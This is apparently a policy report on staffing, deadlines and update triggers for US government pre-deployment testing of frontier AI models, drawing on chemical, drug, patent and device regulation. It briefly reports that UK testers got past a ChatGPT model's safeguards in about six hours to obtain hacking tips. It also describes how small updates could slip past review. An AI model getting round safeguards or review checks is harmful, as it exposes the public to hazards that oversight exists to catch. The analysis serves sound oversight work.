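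The tester then has to decide whether to finish a review after the window has closed. If the team testing Kestrel starts on March 16, it will have done 15 of the 40 days' work when the window closes. It could continue until April 24, but another model would wait in the meantime and might also reach the market untested. If the team drops Kestrel, nobody learns about the biological risk. A team that always starts with the oldest submission can keep beginning reviews with too few days left to finish them.

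Testers could also shorten each evaluation, since some useful tests are quick. British testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An overloaded tester could reasonably attack the safeguards first.

Measuring what a model can do is harder to shorten. The AI Security Institute warned that cheaper tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. The institute was writing about computing budgets, but a shortage of staff time probably has a similar effect. IFP, a think tank, notes that testers have to experiment with different setups to bring out a model's full abilities,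 then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly or failed because the question was flawed. If they stop early, they can't tell an ability they haven't found from one the model lacks. Hurried capability tests will therefore tend to make models look safer than they are.

### CAISI's money, staff and workload

CAISI received $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP puts the total at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years. The loan explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times.

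Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The Star puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, which would mean CAISI has about 30. IFP's cost estimates give a similar number. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, then adds 10 percent for overhead and a further 18 percent for contracts and computing. That comes to about $454,000 a person, so $15 million would pay for 33 people.

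| Budget | Per year | Staff at IFP's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| The same with the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | 185 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 220 |

These are rough figures for the whole organization, including managers and people who write standards. If each testing team had six members, the six teams in the queueing example would need 36 people, more than CAISI's entire estimated staff. IFP's $84 million plan includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, enough for about 39 technical employees at the plan's rate per employee. That is barely enough people for six teams, and they would also have to keep track of foreign models.

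The example would require 37 evaluations a year, while CAISI had done just over 40 in total by May 2026. The comparison is loose because the total doesn't show how long each evaluation took, and not all of the evaluations were of unreleased models.

Later totals are hard to find because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Senator Budd of North Carolina wrote to two White House officials about this in June (Budd, 2026). But NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that came out that month, so evaluation work evidently continued.

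The center has also lost leaders. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Those three would be about a tenth of the estimated staff.

Few in Washington defend CAISI's present budget. At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, and Obernolte said it would eventually need nearly $100 million a year. Sexton (2026) calls for at least that much in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, arguing that $15 million is too little to assess models systematically.

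H.R. 9363, the bill that would make CAISI permanent, would authorize no more than $20 million, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Transformer attributes the limit to a House rule that keeps bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

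A larger CAISI budget would do little to help testing under the Gottheimer and Warner bills, which assign it to the NSA. The NSA is far larger, but the public can't see how many of its specialists could test AI models or what other work they would have to put aside.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

American chemicals law has tried both default release and a required finding, with the same agency and the same 90-day limit.

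Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days for good cause, and it could restrict the chemical if it acted in time. If it took no action, the company could start production, which made this a system of default release.

The EPA often had little test data on the chemicals it reviewed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. The law didn't require companies to test a chemical before submitting it, so EPA scientists often estimated its hazards from chemicals with a similar structure. By 2005, companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and the reviews had led to some action to reduce the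 risks of more than 3,500, or 11 percent.

That record shows that the review still mattered despite default release. Companies had reason to cooperate because the EPA could restrict their products, and they often agreed to suspend the clock while they negotiated. But the remaining 89 percent included chemicals that the EPA had examined and found acceptable, and others it knew too little about to restrict. An outsider who saw that the 90 days had expired couldn't tell which group a chemical belonged to.

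Congress changed the rule in June 2016. Since then the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before production can begin. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may proceed. If it finds a possible risk or lacks the information to judge, it must impose restrictions. The 90-day limit stayed, but a company can no longer start production just because the review is late. It gets its fee back instead, unless it caused the delay.

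The change took effect at once, including for chemicals already under review, and the EPA soon had a backlog of more than 600 cases, which it said in August 2017 it had cleared. But the delays continued. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022, and attributed some of the missed deadlines to gaps in workforce planning. In May 2025 the EPA counted 504 new chemicals whose reviews had passed the legal limit.

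Chemical manufacturers see this as evidence that the required finding harms innovation. The American Chemistry Council, their main trade group, has argued that long and unpredictable reviews encourage companies to launch new products abroad. Some of those products may be safer than the chemicals they would replace, so a delay can also harm people's health.

The Environmental Defense Fund argued that some backlog was to be expected when the EPA began applying a stricter standard, and it objected to how the agency cleared that backlog in 2017. In its view, the EPA focused too much on the uses a company intended and too little on other foreseeable ones. In 2021, several EPA scientists alleged that managers had pressed them to play down the hazards of new chemicals. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2024 that three of them had suffered retaliation. That finding supports the concern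 about pressure inside the agency, but it doesn't establish how many assessments were wrong.

The figures measure reviews and restrictions rather than illness, so neither reading settles whether people are safer. They do show that changing what happens when a deadline expires, without providing enough staff for the work, mainly changed who bore the burden of the shortage. Before 2016 the public bore it, because chemicals entered the market with little scrutiny. Afterwards companies bore more of it through delays, which at least made the shortage visible to Congress. An AI law that required a finding from today's CAISI would probably produce a similar queue.

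### Paying for capacity with fees

The 1976 chemicals law capped the fee for a new-chemical notice at $2,500. The 2016 amendments let the EPA recover about a quarter of certain program costs from companies, and in 2024 the agency raised the standard fee to $37,000. The EPA missed deadlines in those years, which suggests that fees alone don't produce timely reviews, especially if they cover only a small part of the cost. Drug companies pay much larger fees linked to review deadlines.

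Frontier developers could afford the full cost. At IFP's rates, six teams of six would cost about $16 million a year, or roughly $440,000 for each of the 37 models in the example. Classified computing would add more, but the total would still be small for a company that spends billions on data centers.

An annual fee on each developer would work better than a charge per model, because the tester has to pay its staff even in months with no submissions. Congress should also not copy the refund for late reviews. With four teams in the queueing example, 57 percent of evaluations would run past 30 days, so refunds would take more than half the fee income of an already understaffed tester.

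Fees alone can't solve the hiring problem. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. OpenAI's blueprint recommends the fast hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor program, but Khan points out that these powers speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. She also warns that an evaluator has to recruit people from the laboratories it tests, which calls for rules on conflicts of interest.

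### Testing the riskiest models first

A tester with a queue can move some models ahead of others that arrived earlier. Suppose a quarter of the models in the four-team example go to the front because they seem unusually dangerous. Their average wait falls from 17 days to 5, while the average for the other models rises to 21. Total waiting time stays the same, but the models most likely to go untested are now those that seem least risky.

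The evaluator would have to set priorities before testing, when a model's risk is hard to judge. The developer's own test results would help, as would a two-day screening test by the government. A plan to release the weights should also move a model up the queue. Developers might understate a model's abilities to avoid attention. Under default release, though, a low-priority model is more likely to go to market untested, and some companies would want the government's findings for their customers. The incentive is worse under a rule that blocks release until the review ends, because a developer could get a faster review by making its model sound dangerous.

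### Borrowing specialists from other agencies

The Energy Department's national laboratories employ many of the people who understand biological, chemical and nuclear risks. CAISI's remit already includes working with that department, and IFP expects other agencies to help build the tests that need such expertise. IFP also suggests borrowing staff from partner agencies, but regards this as a stopgap that couldn't support even a minimal CAISI.

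The BRIDGE AI Act, a House Republican bill, would start a pilot program to bring AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into CISA, the cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The program wouldn't supply staff to CAISI, but a similar one could.

Borrowed staff are best suited to temporary surges. Suppose CAISI had four permanent teams and could call in two more whenever all four were busy. If the extra teams could start immediately, models would wait no longer than with six permanent teams, but CAISI would need at least one extra team only about 21 percent of the time.

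The hard part is getting the reserve teams started immediately. Khan notes that the security clearances and the channels for sharing classified material between agencies don't yet exist in usable form. A biologist who needed six weeks to get a clearance would arrive after Kestrel's window had closed, so the teams would have to be cleared and trained on CAISI's systems before the surge began. Their home laboratories would also have to agree in advance to release them, perhaps on two days' notice and in the middle of other work.

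## Whether deadlines lead to rubber-stamping: drug and patent review

An overloaded tester can meet its deadlines by checking each case less carefully, which critics call rubber-stamping. This is harder to spot than a late review because a hurried report can look much like a thorough one. The best evidence comes from American drug and patent review, where researchers can compare hurried decisions with what later happened to the drugs and patents.

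### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send its safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't act within 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling. This was deemed approval, since the FDA had the power to refuse. But refusing was difficult, because the reviewer had to be able to prove that the drug was unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

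In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and Merrell regarded American approval as a formality. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. They found it "incomplete in many respects", as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports. Merrell had sent too few physicians' reports, and most were testimonials.

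Kelsey had no data showing that thalidomide was dangerous, so she couldn't refuse Merrell's application on that ground. Instead, she told the company that the application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day period began. Merrell's staff complained to her superiors and phoned her repeatedly, and the review lasted more than a year, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Meanwhile, doctors abroad were reporting severe birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken the drug. German sales ended in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its American application four months later.

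Kelsey's objections kept thalidomide off the American market until evidence from abroad stopped the drug. She could hold it back because an application with poor studies counted as incomplete. Judging studies takes longer than checking a list of documents, so if she had had only five working days to name everything missing, she might not have learned in time how weak the studies were. Such a limit would suit AI submissions in other ways, but a statute that includes it should give testers another way to respond to weak evidence, such as extending the review and giving reasons.

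Kelsey was also lucky to have no backlog, because thalidomide was only her second application, according to Smithsonian Magazine. She recalled that at least one drug reached the market because its 60th day had passed. Warsh (2018) adds that the popular story of one woman against a powerful company leaves out the FDA team and the new professional standards it applied.

Congress ended deemed approval for drugs in October 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and it must show that the drug works, not just that it is safe. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market. Congress made a similar change for chemicals in 2016.

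### Target dates after 1992

The new rule led to the opposite complaint. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics objected less to the drugs the FDA refused than to how long it took to approve the others (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid fees that funded more reviewers and the FDA committed to target dates for 90 percent of its reviews.

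The FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug was initially 12 months, then 10 months from 1997. Priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory alternative, had a target of six months. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average can exceed the target because the FDA can meet its deadline by asking the company for more work.

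No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, and a drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses one. But by missing them, the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. Once a drug's target date had passed, the drug no longer counted toward the annual goal, so the FDA had less reason to hurry.

### Approvals just before the target date

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, reported with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn that drugs approved shortly before their target dates later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the result in the same journal that year. In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and three new coauthors examined a longer period and checked the result with several statistical methods.

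They first looked at timing, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month target, they report that this chance rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Reviews before 1992 had no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the target did. That move is hard to explain except by the target, although the drop after month 10 was too small to be statistically clear.

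The safety analysis covered 337 drugs from 1993 onward. Carpenter and his coauthors compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the target date with drugs it approved at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

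| Later event | Odds ratio for approvals near the target date | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| End of sales of one form or dose | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, for example, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12 in 100 of those approved near the target date were withdrawn. Withdrawals are rare, though, so the real difference could be modest or very large. The drugs approved near the target date also had about 70 percent more safety alerts.

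Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes at the end of a review, when officials settle the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under target dates were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before the dates were introduced. Drugs approved near their target date may have been even less likely to, but this was clear in only one of two statistical models.

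The main weakness of the comparison is that the drugs that reached the target date were not chosen at random. Some may have taken that long because their data were harder to interpret, and a careful reviewer with unlimited time might have made the same mistakes. The statistical controls can correct only for differences the researchers could measure.

### Studies of drugs as a whole

If target dates had made drug review much worse overall, drugs approved after 1992 should have had more safety problems than earlier ones. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the rate of black-box warnings. One coauthor, Clark Nardinelli, was among the FDA officials who had disputed Carpenter's 2008 result.

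Both findings could be correct. The fees paid for more reviewers, so reviews away from the target date may have improved while those close to it got worse. Patients would then have received drugs sooner, with the overall rate of warnings unchanged. But comparing warnings doesn't show whether withdrawals rose, and finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a small one.

Another doubt comes from *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, a study by FDA officials (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They found that serious safety events were more common among priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval. Most other easily quantified information didn't predict later problems. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid these events with the data they then received. If so, a longer review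 would not have prevented many of them. However, how carefully reviewers read a file is hard to quantify, so the study may have missed its effect.

Their result for priority drugs also illustrates that a later warning doesn't always mean the review failed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that these drugs treat more serious conditions, so doctors accept a greater risk.

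A study of 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 again found more safety events after approvals near the deadline, according to Patient Care Online. Its period overlaps with the 2012 paper's, so the two findings are only partly independent. Only three of the 123 safety events it counted were withdrawals, so there is much more data linking deadlines to later warnings than to withdrawals.

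### December approvals

Officials may also rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. The data covered 3,312 American applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

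Approvals rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. Formal targets can't easily explain these increases, because each target runs from the date of the application. An annual quota can't explain the American increase either, because the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

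Drugs approved in December drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. In the most demanding comparison, the evidence for this difference was statistically strong in Europe but barely suggestive in the United States. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, drugs approved that month in the United States drew a further 10 percent more reports. This fits the idea that a heavier workload leads to worse reviews.

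Cohen and his coauthors also checked whether the December drugs were riskier to begin with. By their measures, these drugs were no more novel than others, and the FDA had not taken longer to review them. The researchers also worked out when each American drug would have been approved if its review had finished on time, and found that drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than others. The problem therefore seems to come from when officials made the decision rather than when companies applied.

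Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of safety, because widely used drugs produce more of them and many problems go unreported. The American result remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. Their estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed reviews is much less certain, because a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from quicker approval, and the researchers call the overall effect on welfare unclear.

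They also cite the FDA officials' 2008 reply and the 2017 FDA study as challenges to Carpenter's results. Their own findings don't depend on his data on target dates, but both they and Carpenter have to infer the quality of a review from what happened years later.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent review allows a stronger test, because researchers can follow the same examiner as the time for each application shrinks. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used records on more than a million American applications and about 9,000 examiners. Each time an examiner is promoted to a higher pay grade, the US Patent Office cuts the time allotted per application by 10 to 15 percent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest.

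When patent examiners had about half as much time, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure adjusts for their growing experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and objected less often that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes a lot of work to support.

The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions also submitted for patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After American examiners were promoted, the foreign offices agreed less often with their decisions to grant patents.

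Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners shouldn't be getting better inventions. The most senior examiners also get less supervision, which could itself raise their grant rates. But grant rates also rose at lower promotions, where supervision stayed the same.

Patent law gives hurried examiners a reason to grant applications. It presumes that an applicant deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant one unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse. A grant needs almost no explanation, while even a weak refusal takes time to write, and the applicant may send a reply that the examiner has to deal with.

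### Less scrutiny, easier cases or postponed refusals

A cluster of approvals at a deadline doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Officials may finish the easy cases early and hold them until the date approaches, which would bunch approvals together without any loss of scrutiny. In that case, drugs approved near the deadline should be safer than average, but the drug studies found that they were less safe.

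The drugs still under review at the deadline could also be the hard cases, which would have more problems later partly because they were riskier from the start. Cohen and his coauthors found little sign of this for December approvals, and the patent study largely avoids the problem through random assignment. It could still explain at least part of Carpenter's result.

Officials may also approve drugs by the target date but put off cases they are inclined to refuse. Approvals would then dominate just before the date even if nobody had approved a bad drug. Carpenter's team left out refused drugs because the FDA's data on them were incomplete and because a refusal just before the date sends the work back to the company with little risk to the FDA's reputation. Cohen's team couldn't see when refusals happened, so neither study can show how the balance between approvals and refusals changed at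 a deadline.

Postponed refusals could explain why approvals bunch near deadlines, but not why the drugs approved then had more safety problems. The patent study is also more informative on this point because it includes both granted applications and those that ended without a patent. Less scrutiny is the best explanation for the patent results and a plausible one for much of the drug evidence, but how much it affects drug safety is still very uncertain.

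### A tester that reports but does not approve

CAISI can't grant anything, so it has no direct equivalent of a hurried approval. It also doesn't lose money for missing a 30-day target under the voluntary order, whereas the FDA could lose money for missing its targets under the 1992 law. The odds ratios for drugs therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many dangerous models a late or hurried CAISI review would miss.

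The patent examiners' problem could still arise in the testers' reports. The testers would need strong evidence to report that Kestrel gives substantial help towards a biological weapon, probably from repeated tests and a check by an outside specialist. A reassuring report would take less work, just as granting a patent takes less work than rejecting it, so a tight deadline would make one more likely.

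The December findings suggest that the 30-day window could put pressure on testers even in a voluntary scheme. If the developer has scheduled a launch and the White House expects an answer, the testers may hurry even if there is no legal penalty for being late. They could also hurry before Thanksgiving, regardless of how much of the window is left.

Postponing a refusal would be much more dangerous under default release than in drug review, because the model could go on sale before testers reported worrying results.

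### What bunching at day 30 would look like

If the tester published the dates and window length of each review, researchers could repeat Carpenter's timing test in days instead of months. For each day, they would calculate what share of the reviews still open finished that day. A sharp rise just before day 30 and a fall afterwards would suggest that the deadline was affecting the work. Under the voluntary order, some windows might last only 12 days, so researchers would have to group the results by the last day of each window.

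Suppose 37 models start testing in a year without waiting, and their evaluation times follow the queueing example's 30-day average. About 15 would still be under test at the end of day 27, and one or two of those would normally finish in the next three days. If eight finished instead, the tester would almost certainly be working to the deadline. The fall in completions after day 30 is weaker evidence under default release, because the tester may abandon reviews once the models are on sale. CAISI's evaluations from before any mandatory window would be a useful baseline if CAISI published how long each one took.

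Researchers couldn't judge from timing alone whether the reports were worse, because a well-organized team might plan a full set of tests to end on day 30. They would also need a record of the completed tests and a second, longer evaluation of some models.

| Explanation | Reports finished just before day 30 | Longer retest |
|---|---|---|
| Less scrutiny | More tests shortened or left out | Finds abilities that the first report missed |
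| Easier cases | Full tests with few worrying results | Mostly agrees with the first report |
| Postponed bad news | Mostly reassuring, while worrying reports come after day 30 | Mostly agrees with the first report |

The tester should choose the models for retesting at random from reports finished both near the deadline and well before it. The British institute could do some of the retests, much as Frakes and Wasserman used decisions from the European and Japanese patent offices as a second opinion. Waiting for accidents instead would take too long, because at 37 models a year a study would need about nine years to cover as many models as Carpenter's team had drugs. Investigators also often couldn't tell which model had helped with an attack.

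## Shorter reviews for incremental model updates

After launching a frontier model, developers continue to train it on new examples, connect it to new software, adjust its safeguards and fix faults, sometimes every week. If Kestrel's developer submitted an update every seven days and each needed a 30-day evaluation, at least four evaluations of that model would be under way at any time. Five such developers would keep 21 teams busy, while the new models in the queueing example needed only about three.

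Exempting every update would be worse, because a developer could put a modest version of Kestrel through the full review and then make it much stronger through updates that nobody examined. A review law therefore needs both an expedited track, which is a shorter or lighter review for updates thought to carry little new risk, and a trigger that sends other updates to full review.

### Why a small change can matter

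Most of a model's training computation usually goes into pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of data. Developers then shape the result in post-training, which uses much less computation. Post-training includes the fine-tuning that De Mooy says a computing threshold can miss. Fine-tuning Kestrel on a few thousand worked solutions by expert biologists might improve its laboratory advice considerably and add almost nothing to its total training computation.

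Some changes involve no training. In March, Kestrel might be able to write attack code but need a person to run each command. If the developer then gives it a tool that runs commands, the same model can carry out the attack itself. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can also help it solve problems it used to fail.

Small changes to safeguards can be just as important. Suppose Kestrel's filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous biology requests but also annoys students by refusing harmless ones. The developer loosens it, and it now blocks 97 percent. That two-percentage-point drop lets through three times as many dangerous requests.

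Many updates fix a safeguard rather than add risk. If a developer had to wait 30 days to release the fix, users would stay exposed to the flaw during that time.

### The triggers on offer

OpenAI wants a federal law to set "clear thresholds" for when later versions of a model need another evaluation. It also wants the law to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of improved versions and learning from how people use each one. The blueprint doesn't suggest a threshold or say what it should be based on, so Congress or CAISI would have to decide both.

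Anthropic (2026) gives a more specific trigger, though it wrote this one for system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. A developer would have to publish a card when it offers a covered model for general access and either of two conditions holds in a listed risk area, such as biological weapons:

- the model is materially more capable than any covered model the developer has deployed before
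- its safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability

The condition on safeguards would catch Kestrel's loosened filter even though the model hadn't changed. The condition on capability is easier to get around, because every release raises the level that the next one must exceed. If each update is only slightly better than the last, none may count as "materially" more capable. Anthropic would also require a risk report at least every six months that discusses material changes since the previous one. That would reveal gradual gains in capability, but a developer that updates its model weekly could release about 26 updates between reports.

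The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) measure computing power instead. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The threshold is relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model.

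Suppose Kestrel's training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Another company could then use up to 10^26 operations to modify it without exceeding the limit. If that company didn't know Kestrel's training total and couldn't estimate it, the limit would be a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold for the most capable models, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is 30 times lower.

The European Commission applies this test only to outside companies. It treats everything the original developer does after the main pre-training run as work on the same model, so Kestrel's own developer could never create a new model by updating Kestrel. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is high to spare most companies that fine-tune models. The threshold determines who has legal duties and wasn't designed to detect danger. Adding a tool or weakening a filter might use no training computation.

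The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that follows it must update its risk report if it has reason to think that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, additional tools or more computation at the time of use. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market, but it needn't repeat the parts that still apply.

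The code also provides for lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the company sets in advance. These points could be based on time, training computation or the number of people with access. For its most capable models, the company must generally send an updated report every six months, unless nothing has changed, a better model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

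| Trigger | What it compares the update with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thresholds | Not specified | No measure or number |
| Anthropic's system-card test | The developer's own earlier models | Small steps may never count as material |
| European Commission's compute test | The original model's training computation | Leaves out tools, safeguards and the developer's own updates |
| EU code of practice | The company's case for accepting the risks | The company judges its own case |

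The EU code has the best list of changes to look for. But the company does the assessment itself and has five business days after approving an updated report to send it to the EU's AI Office, so officials may not read it until after the new version is on sale. An American law could use the same list but let the government tester decide which updates need a review.

### Thirty days for changes to medical devices

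Many medical devices reach the American market through Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The FDA has 90 days for an ordinary review. Since 1998 it has also offered a review of about 30 days, the Special 510(k), for companies that change their own devices.

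FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019) sets three main conditions. The company must have the right to sell the existing device. If the change needs new performance data, there must be a well-established method for producing them. The FDA must be able to judge the results from a summary rather than complete test reports. A change generally doesn't qualify if it involves more than three scientific disciplines, or if a recent inspection found relevant faults in how the company controls its designs.

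The company chooses the track, but the FDA decides whether the change belongs there. If it doesn't, the reviewer gets a manager's agreement, gives the company reasons and converts the application to an ordinary one. The review period still runs from the original receipt date, according to FDA's *How To Prepare A Special 510(k)*. If the FDA converts an accepted application on day 25, it has 65 days left. In practice, a conversion can delay the company much longer, because the ordinary track usually requires the full test reports, and the FDA often refuses the converted application until it has them.

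The FDA used to decide eligibility for the Special 510(k) program by the kind of change, and excluded any that affected a device's intended use or fundamental technology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finalizes Updates to the Special 510(k) Program* describes companies' frustration when changes that met those conditions still went to ordinary review because the FDA wanted to see the data. The 2019 conditions address this by basing eligibility on how the FDA can check the change.

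That approach would suit AI updates. Testers could check a new version of Kestrel's safeguards in a few days if they already had attacks that worked on the old version. A memory feature that lets Kestrel pursue a goal for weeks might take very little code to add, but it should get a full review if nobody has a reliable test for it.

### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

AI software in medical devices raises the same problem as weekly model updates, because companies want to retrain it on new data. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them, and the results each change must achieve. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

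Suppose a program finds signs of stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still detects at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company can release a version that detects 96 percent to hospitals at once. It would need a new application for a version that detects 93 percent or one that looks for tumors, because the plan covers neither.

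Congress also restricted which version of a device can serve as a predicate for later devices. A company may compare its new device only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not with versions changed under the plan.

Kestrel's developer could submit a similar plan during the first full review. The plan might cover monthly training on programming languages, and the developer would promise to repeat the cyber and biological tests after each round and release the update only if the scores stayed within agreed limits. The developer wouldn't have to predict exactly how the training would affect Kestrel, but it would have to commit to the tests before seeing the results.

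### Light review for mergers and building projects

Merger and environmental authorities handle most cases through lighter procedures, and they keep the power to move a case to full review.

| Procedure | Who decides eligibility | Time | Move to full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special 510(k) | FDA, after the company applies | About 30 days | FDA converts the application and gives reasons |
| Device change plan | FDA approves the plan, then the company applies it | No wait for each change | A change outside the plan needs a new application |
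| Early termination of a US merger wait | Both agencies, if the companies ask | Any time before day 30 | An agency issues a second request |
| EU simplified merger procedure | European Commission, under published criteria | Up to 25 working days | The Commission returns the case to the normal procedure |
| Categorical exclusion under NEPA | The federal agency, from its list of routine actions | No general limit | Unusual circumstances lead to an environmental assessment |

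With early termination, companies still have to submit a complete filing, but the agencies can end the review once they decide they don't need the remaining days. An AI tester could likewise end its review of an update that looks harmless after two days. This is the safest way to save time, but it saves the least work because somebody still has to look at every case.

The EU's simplified procedure reduces the paperwork too. It covers, for example, mergers between competitors whose combined market share is below 20 percent. The Commission aims to decide soon after the 15th working day, once other authorities have had time to raise concerns. It can still demand the long notification form if the case turns out to be harder than it looked. Companies can predict fairly well from their market shares which procedure they will get, but AI testers don't yet have a comparably simple number for risk.

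Environmental agencies decide in advance which kinds of action are routine, such as repairing an existing trail, and exclude them from detailed review. Before relying on an exclusion, they check for unusual circumstances, such as an endangered species beside the trail. They are also not allowed to split a large project, such as a highway through a forest, into pieces small enough to qualify for an exclusion.

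### Ten small updates

AI updates can add up in the same way. Suppose Kestrel completes 400 of 1,000 tasks in a cyber test during its full review. The law requires another full review if an update scores at least 5 percent higher than the version before it. The developer then releases ten updates, each scoring 4.9 percent higher than the last.

After ten updates, Kestrel's score is 400 × 1.049^10, or about 645 tasks. That is 61 percent higher than the score of the version the testers examined, and no update has triggered a review. Ordinary monthly improvements could produce this result in less than a year, even if the developer didn't plan it.

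The outcome depends on both the threshold and the version that serves as the baseline.

| Threshold | Baseline | Updates that need full review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Previous version | None |
| 5% | Last fully tested version | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 |
| 20% | Last fully tested version | 4 and 8 |
| 20% | Original version, permanently | 4 to 10 |

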